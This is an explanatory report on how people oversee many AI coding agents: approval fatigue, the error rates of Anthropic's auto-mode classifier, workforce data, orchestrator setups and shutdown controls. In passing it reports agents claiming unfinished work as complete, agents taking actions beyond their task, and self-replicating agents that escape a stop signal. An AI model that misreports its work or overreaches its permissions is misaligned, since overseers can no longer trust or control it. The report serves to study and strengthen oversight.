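Recent surveys provide more direct evidence of approval fatigue. Of 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code (61%) than among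 the rest (67%). It was higher among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%).

All these answers are self-reports, but Anthropic also had a research vendor test what people do. The vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding session and replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the rates in the earlier table, one agent sends 50 prompts in two and a half hours, while twelve agents together send that many in 13 minutes. If attention declines with the number of prompts a person has seen, it declines sooner when that person runs more agents.

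The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened within that environment, so low stakes alone don't explain it. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative it compared them with.

Fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even at the start. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of only 18 actions. When the agent asked about each action, they approved 40% of those that went beyond its task. People may also read a request without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to prompts that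 showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions into one review, and the much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that this could help. They also want organisations to rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI. Managers could track whether review times fall as tasks grow more complex, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

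Approving prompts without reading them would probably not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the system, and clicking "approve" doesn't show that they can do any of this. But the article doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for products under Annex I start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An ordinary coding assistant may never fall under Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems.

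### Letting a model decide

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by giving most of the decisions to another model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been accepting 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. At these rates, people spent most of their effort on requests they were going to allow. They may still have been reading carefully, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe.

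In auto mode, the agent can read information and make edits inside the project without a check. A classifier model checks all other actions, including commands, web requests and launching other agents. It compares each action with what the user asked for and with a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them.

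When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a simpler version that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built earlier. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. In the example with 20 requests an hour, that would leave two for the person to review. Auto mode removes even more requests, because the person never sees most of the blocked actions.

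Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the default on every plan in newer versions. Users who keep the default settings have therefore moved from approving the agent's actions (human in the loop) to monitoring them (human on the loop).

Anthropic has tested the classifier on several sets of actions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* also summarises an independent stress test of 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous instructions.

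| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions wrongly allowed | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | – |
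| Independent stress test | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure comes from nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The 81% figure comes from the stress test, which used an earlier model and instructions that deliberately left the limits of permission unclear, so it isn't an estimate for everyday work. Both results suggest that the classifier is weakest at determining what a person meant to permit, which is a form of control loss.

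An agent can usually recover from a wrongly blocked action by trying a different approach, but a wrongly allowed action takes effect before any person sees it.

### Fewer prompts and more code to review

Auto mode blocked far more of the vendor's dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%, so a human check as inattentive as the testers' would have added almost nothing.

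Out of 100 dangerous commands, the testers would let through about 86 and auto mode's classifier 11. Replacing the testers with auto mode would meet the standard for extending a person's span, because auto mode catches a larger share of errors however many agents are running. If the total number of missed errors matters, the advantage lasts only until the agents produce about eight times as many dangerous commands.

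The result also depends on how carefully the person checked commands before. A careful reader who caught 95 of the 100 commands would miss five, so switching to auto mode would more than double the misses. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

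Evidence from real use favours auto mode but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had already flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

With fewer prompts, agents spend less time waiting for people and produce more work for people to check. According to Anthropic, people on its team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. At Adobe and Nuro, agents work through long tasks in auto mode and engineers receive finished pull requests to review.

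Many developers already find that review difficult. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% had trouble reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. Forty-one percent said agents often reported work as complete when parts were missing or broken. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have no record of an action that the classifier wrongly allowed and that left no trace in the code.

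## Anthropic's workforce in 2026: six agent hours for each human hour

With auto mode, developers answer fewer prompts and check more finished work. Anthropic has reorganised much of its work around agents, and its researchers reported in October 2026 that by August, the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked (Wilmers, Catipon et al., *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what the agents could produce.

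The researchers drew on employment records, logs of AI use, counts of finished work, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and hiring scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees to help explain the numbers. Logs are more reliable than people's memories of how they work. But Anthropic published only totals and charts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The company also tripled in size within a year, which may explain some of the changes.

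### What six to one counts

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, sets out the definitions on which the ratio depends. The researchers assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. They counted only sessions that an employee ran directly, plus the hours of any subagents (agents that another agent launches). They left out waits of more than 30 minutes and all fully autonomous agents. In the research departments alone, the ratio was 19 to one.

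At six to one, an employee who works 40 hours a week has agents that work 240. That averages six agents at a time if they run only during the employee's hours, or 1.4 if they run evenly day and night. A single session that launches five subagents for an hour can add about six agent hours, although the employee may deal with only one agent. The ratio therefore measures agent work per hour of human attention, not the number of agents each person supervises.

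Engineers also made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from other changes, the researchers compared 192 engineers who started using agents with 74 who didn't, allowing for differences between individuals and between months. Those who started using agents added much more code afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. Some may have started because a large coding project was about to begin.

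### Agents that wait for people

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. If each session has one agent, an employee needs five open sessions to keep an average of one agent working. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of this.

The figure would mean less if it included nights, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a share of "elapsed time", which could include them. If an agent works for three hours and 45 minutes, finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m., 80% of that session is waiting, even if the employee answered every question immediately during the day. Nights would make little difference if the researchers excluded long waits here, as they did when counting agent hours.

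Even daytime waiting may not matter much. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Under the formula that Cummings and Mitchell developed for drones, an agent that works for 12 minutes of every hour and waits for 48 gives a fan-out of 12/48 + 1 = 1.25, so one person could barely manage a second agent. That warning makes sense for a drone, but a coding agent that has finished and saved its work can usually wait with little harm, and an engineer may deliberately start more agents than necessary so that a result is always ready.

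Long waits can even be a sign of careful supervision, since employees could avoid most of them by approving everything without reading it. The 80% figure shows that agents could do more if people responded faster, but it doesn't show how well people check the agents' work.

### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read a week of output from their own agents. They converted each token to 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

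hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60)

An hour of reading therefore covers 20,000 tokens, or 15,000 words. The table shows the reading times that Hochstein reports for four groups of staff, along with figures calculated from them.

| Department | Words per week | Hours to read | Share of a 40-hour week | Share an employee could read in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 180,000 | 12 | 30% | 83% |
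| Legal, policy and trust | 390,000 | 26 | 65% | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 645,000 | 43 | 108% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 6.4 million | 424 | 1,060% | 2% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer who never slept would need two and a half weeks to read one week's output.

Data from outside the company suggest that ordinary conversations with an agent don't produce this much text. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 235,000 users of Claude Code, whose agents wrote an average of 2,400 words after each prompt. Reading that takes nearly ten minutes. To get 6.4 million words at that rate, an engineer would have to send about 2,650 prompts in a 40-hour week, or more than one a minute. Longer runs and subagents probably account for much of the difference, and a few very heavy users may raise the average.

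The estimate could be too high or too low. Checking a contract or complicated code takes longer than reading prose at 250 words a minute, but agents also write many drafts and notes that nobody needs to read. Neither correction is likely to close the gap in engineering. People there would have to be able to ignore more than 90% of the text to fit the rest into a working week, so a company can't honestly promise that its engineers read everything their agents write.

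People can still check agents' work well without reading all of it. Suppose a finance agent matches 5,000 invoices to payments and gets 2% of them wrong. An employee who checks 150 matches at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but will find only about three of the 100. A program that compares the totals covers all 5,000 matches but misses mistakes that cancel each other out. Good checking combines such methods, and the number of errors it catches depends more on the methods than on how much of the text someone reads.

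An employee can also concentrate on the decisions that matter most. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. An employee can check in a few minutes whether a plan matches what they wanted, and leave the agent's own choices, such as which files to change, to tests and other checks.

### Work on managing the agents

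Employees responded to the large volume of output by using Claude to help manage it, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". This includes writing reusable instructions for agents, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Hochstein reports that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

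An automatic classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so they are approximate. They also count sessions, not employees' time, and a session can last a minute or an afternoon. The amount of this work may have grown faster than its share. For example, if total sessions doubled from 100 to 200 while the share rose from 10% to 22%, the number of these sessions would have risen from 10 to 44.

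Some of this work is still supervision, since an engineer who used to read an agent's code may now maintain the tool that reads it. But a good instruction or dashboard can save a whole team time. The share alone doesn't show whether employees saved more time than they spent.

Hochstein reports that employees tried writing specifications for runs with many agents, giving agents performance reviews, and having one agent review another's output in a loop. The review loop leaves a person less to read, but the reviewing agent tends to miss errors that it would make itself.

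Employees also built an agent that sorts other agents' requests. An engineer quoted by Hochstein said it was needed because some agents send trivial requests with as much alarm as serious ones, which the engineer compared to treating an unopened juice box like a sliced finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor understanding of what the engineer is doing and trying to achieve. For example, an agent that needs a file name has no information about the nine other requests in the queue.

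A triage agent therefore can't rank requests by how urgent they sound. It has to estimate what will happen if each one waits. Suppose three requests arrive in this order:

| Request | Time the engineer needs | Agents held up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Second | 5 minutes | 6 |
| Third | 2 minutes | 1 |

If the engineer answers them in order of arrival, the agents lose 117 minutes of work between them. If the engineer answers the second request, then the third, then the first, the agents lose 54 minutes. A fourth agent that may be deleting customer records should come before the other three, even if it holds up no other work, because any damage grows while it waits for an answer.

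The engineer spends 17 minutes on the first three requests in either order. Sorting reduces the harm caused by waiting, but it doesn't by itself free any of the engineer's time. To do that, the triage agent has to answer or discard some requests, and the engineer may then never see one that mattered. The agent also has to pass on enough context. In the robot experiment by Crandall and colleagues, operators needed longer for each interaction when software had chosen the robot for them.

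Some of the coordination still happens between people. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from company growth and hiring in non-technical roles, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

### What other companies report

Anthropic is only one company, and it is unusual in that it sells the agents it studied. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an employee who felt "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. In an earlier study, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were privileged to have early access to the latest tools. Its staff may run more agents than people elsewhere would find useful, and may also be better at supervising them.

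Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. This fits what happened at Anthropic, where jobs changed as agents took over tasks. But *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the researchers chose the companies for their variety, so the sample isn't representative. All the companies were American customers of Anthropic. Interviews like these can't establish whether six agent hours per human hour, or 80% waiting, is typical.

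The interviews give a clear example of supervision work moving to other people. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, employees used the term "Claude grenade" for long AI-generated text that someone drops on colleagues. Some heavy users sent their IT team seven-page instructions or had Claude write emails to the whole company. At 500 words a page, seven pages take 14 minutes to read, and the sender may have spent only seconds on them. The sender gets more done, but each recipient has to work out what the sender wanted and whether the text is right. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions.

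Companies also have to find the next generation of supervisors. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and hiring managers put more emphasis on judgment. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Law firms in the interviews partly addressed this by having junior lawyers review AI drafts with senior lawyers, so that the juniors could still learn to recognise a bad draft. This takes some of the senior lawyers' time.

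### From human attention to source control

Anthropic (2026) described a different bottleneck in an engineering account published three days before the workforce study. The systems for storing, building and automatically testing code had replaced coding as what held the company back, because they were designed for human teams. The company merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September.

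Those two numbers may overstate the growth. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The peak is about 12 times the May average, while the early September level is about seven times that average.

Seven people built a replacement for Git, the usual source control system, and the company finished moving to it in five months. The load came largely from automated builds and tests, for which Willison quotes a figure of about 25 million checkouts (fresh copies of the code) a day. That is more than 800 checkouts for every merged change, even at the peak rate of merging.

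Agents wait for people while working on a change, and the finished change then waits for source control and tests. The wait for source control and tests is easier to shorten, because a company can buy more computers and rewrite software, but it can't make its engineers read ten times as fast. If each review took one person ten minutes, reviewing May's daily average would take 52 people eight hours. The September peak would take 633 people, nearly a fifth of a company with about 3,500 employees.

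The number of merges doesn't show how much reviewing people did, a point Lee (2026) makes in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* while promoting a product that measures it. Anthropic also makes heavy use of adversarial review, in which a model tries to find flaws in code. In the passage Willison quotes, the company calls this very effective but sometimes "myopic". While building the new system, skilled engineers had to stop Claude from overcomplicating parts of it to deal with hypothetical problems, so the reviewing agents also created some work for people.

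### The quality of the code

The best evidence on errors comes from the workforce study, which compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. It measured how much of the code was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed in bug fixes, and how often a change was explicitly reverted. Park reports no difference between agents and people in the rates of deletion and reverting.

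This is encouraging because the comparison rules out some obvious explanations, such as better engineers using more agents. But employees may keep the hardest problems for themselves, which would make the agents' code look better than it is. The comparison also can't show a decline that affects both kinds of code. If engineers had less time to review code, errors in human and agent code might rise together, and the difference would still be zero.

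The number of errors can also grow when error rates are equal. An engineer who makes 5.1 times as many changes, with the same share of bad ones, leaves colleagues about five times as many bad changes to find and undo.

Deletions and reverts record only the problems that someone noticed and acted on. A security flaw can stay in the code for much longer than 90 days. At Salesforce, the business software company, code volume grew by about 30% with AI tools, and proposed changes regularly exceeded 1,000 lines. Review time rose from quarter to quarter, except for the largest changes, where it levelled off or fell. The company concluded that its reviewers were no longer properly examining those changes. The revert rate could then stay low because people were finding fewer of the mistakes.

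## One developer, an orchestrator and its specialist agents

Oskar Groth runs Cindori, a Mac app company, by himself. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes how he put an orchestrator between himself and his coding agents. At larger companies, colleagues can end up with the work that agents create. Groth has no colleagues, so he has to do whatever his agents leave undone, and the errors they miss may reach his customers.

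### From carrying messages to giving directions

Before the change, Groth had several agents running on a normal day. One might be fixing a bug while others built a feature, worked on the website or helped with marketing. The agents couldn't see each other's work, so he carried information between them. When a customer reported a bug, he copied the report from the support conversation into a new coding conversation. He also tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code, so that their work wouldn't overlap.

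In summer 2026, OpenAI's Codex app began letting one conversation, or thread, start others and send them messages. Groth used this to give each project an orchestrator that follows a few written rules and builds nothing itself. It opens a separate thread for each piece of work and puts a symbol in the title to mark it as, for example, a bug or a feature. The threads send their questions to the orchestrator, which raises them with Groth in one place and keeps a list of current priorities. Robbins and Lindh, in *Introducing Projects*, describe the same ban on building in the coding tool Cursor, and explain that a coordinator that only delegates is always free to take new instructions.

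At first, each title also had a coloured dot: green when a change was ready for Groth's decision, yellow when the agent needed input and red when it was stuck. He later dropped the dots because Anthropic's Claude app shows each thread's state. The setup worked fairly well in Codex, but he still often went into individual threads. At the end of September he moved the setup to Claude Code and a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. He found this model much better at delegating, following up and bringing him only what needed his attention.

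Groth's weekly counts for one app, Backdrop, show how much the agents' output grew:

| Period in 2026 | Arrangement | Commits per week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January to 6 September | Groth directs each agent | 10 |
| 7 to 27 September | Mostly an orchestrator in Codex | 80 |
| 28 September to 4 October | Move to Claude | 225 |
| 5 to 11 October | Orchestrator in Claude | 1,516 |

The table probably exaggerates the change. Groth used to work for a day or more before making a commit, so the early figure understates his output, and the last row covers a single week. Commit counts also don't measure how many of the changes were wrong. But the figures suggest that the orchestrator alone didn't account for the increase. The agents made about 19 times as many commits a week with Opus 5.5 as in Codex, and Groth credits the model because the setup was the same.

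### What Groth handed over and what he kept

Groth now has three levels of agents. Each area of the business, such as Backdrop or customer support, has its own orchestrator. Each orchestrator has agents under it called "owners", which are each responsible for one outcome and work in their own copy of the code. A top-level orchestrator sends new work to the right area, follows up on anything that has stalled and gives Groth a single digest each morning.

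The agents have therefore taken over most of the routing, remembering and following up that used to fill his day, but he still calls himself the bottleneck. In his diagram of the system, he keeps "taste, direction, money", meaning he decides what is worth building and whether the result is good enough.

Agents now do some of the judging too. In Codex, a green dot meant that a change was waiting for Groth's decision. In the current system, a fresh agent reviews the work before it merges. Groth can't be examining most changes closely himself. Sensei, another of his apps, had 662 pull requests merged in five days, and reviewing each for five minutes would have taken him 11 hours a day. How many errors reach his customers therefore depends largely on the reviewing agents.

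Delegating follow-up on unfinished work to an orchestrator doesn't always work. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a similar system that releases about 50 pull requests a day. Some work stayed 80% finished for too long, so Cate had to search the task board for stalled items and push them through. For larger features, a person also reviews a written specification before the agents start.

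In *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents*, Déramond (2026) treats review time as the limit from the start. He maintains about ten projects in his spare time. One agent, the "conductor", paces the others and brings him one question at a time. He never has to handle many requests at once, but he depends on the conductor to ask the most important question first.

### Why faster agents then add little

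Osmani (2026) argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that a person is the one serial part of a parallel system. Any number of agents can work at once, but every decision that needs real understanding of the code has to wait for the same person. Osmani compares this to a lock in Python that lets only one thread run code at a time, however many threads a program starts.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. Let s be the share of a job's time that can't be speeded up, here the person's share, and let k be how many times faster the rest becomes. Then

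speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a change takes an hour, with 48 minutes of agent work and 12 minutes of a person's time, so s = 0.2.

| Agent speed | Agent's time | Person's time | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 min | 12 min | 60 min | 1 |
| 4 times faster | 12 min | 12 min | 24 min | 2.5 |
| 8 times faster | 6 min | 12 min | 18 min | 3.3 |
| 100 times faster | 0.5 min | 12 min | 12.5 min | 4.8 |

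Even an agent that finished instantly would make the whole job only five times faster. Adding agents has the same limit, because someone who spends 12 minutes on each change can't handle more than five an hour. This is equivalent to the fan-out formula from the robot experiments, which gives 48/12 + 1 = 5 agents.

An orchestrator raises the ceiling only if it reduces those 12 minutes. Suppose the person spends half of that time copying information, remembering which agent is doing what and checking progress. If an orchestrator takes over all of that, the person spends six minutes on each change and the ceiling doubles to ten changes an hour. Groth's experience fits this pattern. After he stopped carrying messages, he reached a much higher rate of output before becoming the bottleneck again, and his remaining work is mostly judgement.

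The person can also cut the 12 minutes by reading less carefully. Output rises just as much, so you can't tell this from a real improvement by counting merged changes. Osmani expects people who run too many agents to review superficially, or to accept the agent's code because they have no attention left to form their own opinion.

Osmani therefore recommends choosing the number of agents by how much code a person can review properly. He thinks that number is in the low single digits for most people. Agents can do part of the checking first by supplying a passing test or a screenshot. Reviewing four agents' work in one sitting also takes less effort than returning to each one separately. In another post, Osmani says agents should stop producing work when human review falls behind. Cate tried something similar while travelling, adding no new tasks and clearing the queue of waiting ones, and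 found it much easier to see what was stuck.

Osmani's low number is based on the assumption that a person reviews every agent's code, but Cursor's engineers don't always do this. Robbins and Lindh report that when the engineers make the same kind of change across hundreds of pull requests, they review closely at first and then less as the fixes hold up. This is reasonable when the changes are alike, because fifty good fixes are evidence that the next one will be good. They are weaker evidence when the coordinator reaches an unusual part of the code, and by then the engineer is reviewing less often.

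Robbins and Lindh also report that Cursor users who are new to this feature merge 30% more pull requests, while those who mainly use it merge six times as many. But engineers choose how much to use it, and those with many similar changes to make have the most reason to, so the feature may not explain the whole difference. The figures come from the company that sells the tool.

### What the person can see below the orchestrator

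Someone who relies on an orchestrator's reports also needs a way to see the agents' work directly. In Codex, Groth could open his agents' threads from the sidebar. Claude Code's "agent view", which Anthropic released as a research preview in May 2026, lists every session on one screen as running, waiting for the person's input or done. The person can open any row to read the full conversation.

Anthropic has since made the orchestrator part of the product. In *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Projects So One Chat Runs Your Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that a person describes the work in one main chat, and a coordinator divides it between parallel threads. An overview shows which threads are done and which need the person. AlphaSignal's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Code Projects to Run Parallel AI Workers Hands-Free* reports that the coordinator now posts updates on the threads without being asked.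 A user can share most threads with colleagues through read-only links, which would let someone else check the work.

These displays help developers notice questions and interruptions they tend to miss, but help less with judging the work. A row shows "blocked" only if the agent has recognised that it needs help, and an agent that has misunderstood its task can finish and appear as "done". A person can open and check a dozen finished threads, but not those of the thousands of agents that one Cursor coordinator can direct.

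OrchVis, a research interface Zhou proposed in October 2025, displays goals rather than agents. In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to San Francisco. The orchestrator splits the request into goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary, which the user can correct before any agent starts. Each goal has conditions that software can check, such as a confirmed ticket under $400. Reviewing the goals first could prevent mistakes like the ticket from the wrong airport, because the user would see the departure city before an agent bought anything.

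While the agents work, a verifier compares their results with the conditions and flags any conflict, such as a flight that clashes with an evening show. The user can then open a panel showing the goals and agents involved, and possible repairs with their predicted cost and risk. The user accepts a repair or asks for a new plan. Only the affected agents pause while the user decides, so a question about the flight needn't delay the hotel booking.

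The verifier also gives each goal a score, which adds the share of essential conditions met to a weighted share of the optional ones:

score = essential met / all essential + λ × (optional met / all optional)

This score can rank a plan that misses an essential condition above one that meets them all. With λ = 0.5, a plan that meets four of five essential conditions and every optional one scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, while a plan that meets all five essential conditions but no optional ones scores 1.0. OrchVis also reports whether the goal has been achieved, and a user would need to check that first. Neither measure covers a condition that the user forgot to state.

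Zhou left user studies of OrchVis to future work but cites earlier research in which people preferred dealing with one orchestrator to managing several conversational agents directly. That research concerned other systems, and preferring an orchestrator doesn't mean people notice more errors with one. A better test would be to plant errors and see whether people find more of them with OrchVis than with a plain list of agents.

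### Eight specialists in a spectroscopy project

*AI Agents as a Research Team* (Gebran and Bentley, 2026) describes how two scientists used an orchestrator with eight specialist roles to study starlight. The team trained a neural network to predict a star's spectrum (the brightness of its light at each wavelength) from properties such as its temperature and chemical composition. One specialist ran the calculations and another criticised the scientific claims. The others handled data, literature, figures, editing, reproducibility and a final review.

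The scientists did more than give final approval. They supplied the research question, 216,651 simulated spectra and notebooks from earlier projects, and they chose the network's nine inputs. The orchestrator proposed each stage, and the scientists approved or changed it before the specialists began. Permission to evaluate a model did not cover training one. The scientists also decided how to report the results.

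The agents themselves found the two most important problems. One evaluation gave an average error of about 0.024. The calculation specialist and the critic traced this to the evaluation using different scalers, the numbers that convert data to a common range, from those used in training. With the right scalers, the error was 0.003681. The scientists reviewed the explanation and accepted the corrected figure.

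The agents also noticed that, above a certain level of magnesium, the network predicted shallower magnesium lines, though more of an element should normally deepen its dark lines in the spectrum. The critic objected to presenting this result as physically realistic, and the scientists decided to publish it as a possible problem. Nobody has yet run the simulations that would show whether the network is wrong.

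Both cases support separating the agent that does the work from the agent that criticises it, but they don't show how often the critic misses something. Gebran and Bentley acknowledge that the published study still had a weakness in its method, because the team used part of its test data to choose between network designs and those data were no longer a fully independent test.

The records don't show how well the arrangement worked, because the account of who did what comes from a summary the orchestrator wrote afterwards. Gebran and Bentley had no complete logs to check it against, and no count of missed errors, human interventions or hours worked. Any problem the orchestrator overlooked or left out would be missing from the account. The scientists estimate that the analysis and first draft took less than a week, but they did not compare this with a single agent or with people working alone.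 The eight roles may not have provided independent opinions, because the records don't show whether the specialists ran on different models.

A complete log would solve part of this problem if the software that runs the agents writes it automatically. The scientists could then check the calculations behind a sample of the critic's approvals.

### Stopping every agent

Developers could once stop an agent by closing their laptop, but that doesn't work for agents that run in the cloud, including those in Cursor's projects and Claude's cloud threads. Stopping the orchestrator may not be enough either, because its specialists can keep running after it can no longer receive their reports.

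A shutdown therefore has to reach every agent. The control software should first block new launches, because an orchestrator that is still running may treat a stopped specialist as a failure and start a replacement. The software also has to cancel scheduled tasks and other triggers. Groth's agents do some recurring work on a schedule, and a Cursor coordinator can start work when a message arrives in a chat channel, so either system could become active again after it seemed to have stopped.

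Passing the stop signal from agent to agent is risky in a large group. Suppose an orchestrator has 12 specialists, and each has launched five helpers, making 72 agents below the orchestrator. If each signal has a 1% chance of getting lost, an average of 1.3 agents will keep running, partly because a specialist that misses the signal can't pass it on to its helpers. The control software can reduce this risk by keeping its own list of agents, stopping each one directly and waiting for confirmation.

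A time limit on each agent protects against stop signals that still get lost. If every agent stops after ten minutes unless the control software renews its permission, an agent that misses the signal runs for at most ten more minutes. The orchestrator must not be able to renew these permissions by itself, or a faulty one could keep its specialists running indefinitely.

Limiting the number of agents matters because agents can launch other agents. Reid and colleagues list replicating populations of agents among the failures that concern safety researchers. If every agent launched two more every ten minutes, one agent would become 729 within an hour, and a person who took 20 minutes to notice would have nine to deal with. A cap would stop the growth at 20 agents, as long as it is enforced by the software that launches them and not just written into their instructions.

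These limits can interrupt useful work, so a stopped job needs a safe way to resume. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that Inkitt, an online fiction publisher, uses for small, low-risk code changes. The coding agents run in short-lived containers with restricted permissions, and the orchestrator limits how often it retries a failed step. The orchestrator also saves the state of each job, so work can continue after an agent's container shuts down. A person still has to approve each change before it merges.

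## What orchestrators pass on, lose and correct

In Gebran and Bentley's spectroscopy project, the orchestrator itself supplied the account of which agent did what. Most people who work through an orchestrator depend on it in the same way. Their request passes down through at least one other agent and the answer returns by the same route, so information can disappear or change at several points.

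Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one such system. Its models are now several generations old, but the design is still common. One test question was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent made a plan and saved it separately, because the system would cut off part of the agent's working text once it passed 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then launched several specialists, which searched the web in parallel and returned their findings. It combined these and decided whether to launch more. A citation agent then matched the claims to sources before the person received the report.

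The table gives invented examples of what could happen to that question at each step.

| Step | Possible loss | Possible invention | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The person wants only current directors | A cut-off date the person never gave | The lead agent asks before starting |
| Division | A company that falls between two specialists | Searches nobody needs | The lead agent sees the gap and launches another specialist |
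| Instructions | Which sources to trust | A database that doesn't exist | A specialist questions the instruction |
| Results | The date of a web page | A name where the search found nothing | Another specialist returns a different list |
| Summary | Failed searches and doubts | Certainty | The lead agent compares conflicting lists |
| Report | The number of companies with no answer | A citation that doesn't support the claim | The citation agent finds no matching passage |

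### Dividing the work

Anthropic's early versions often went wrong when the lead agent divided up the work. It launched 50 specialists for simple questions, and some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent's instructions were also sometimes too short. When it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one specialist looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each specialist interpreted the instruction reasonably, so only an agent or person who could see all three could notice the problem. Anthropic then had the lead agent give every specialist an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

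An orchestrator also needs to know what its specialists can do, but too much of this information can make it perform worse. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) tested an orchestrator with 11 specialists and 72 software tools for managing energy in buildings. When the orchestrator received the full description of every tool at once, the system used 22% of the right tools. When it first chose the tools it needed from a short list and then read only their descriptions, the figure rose to 69%.

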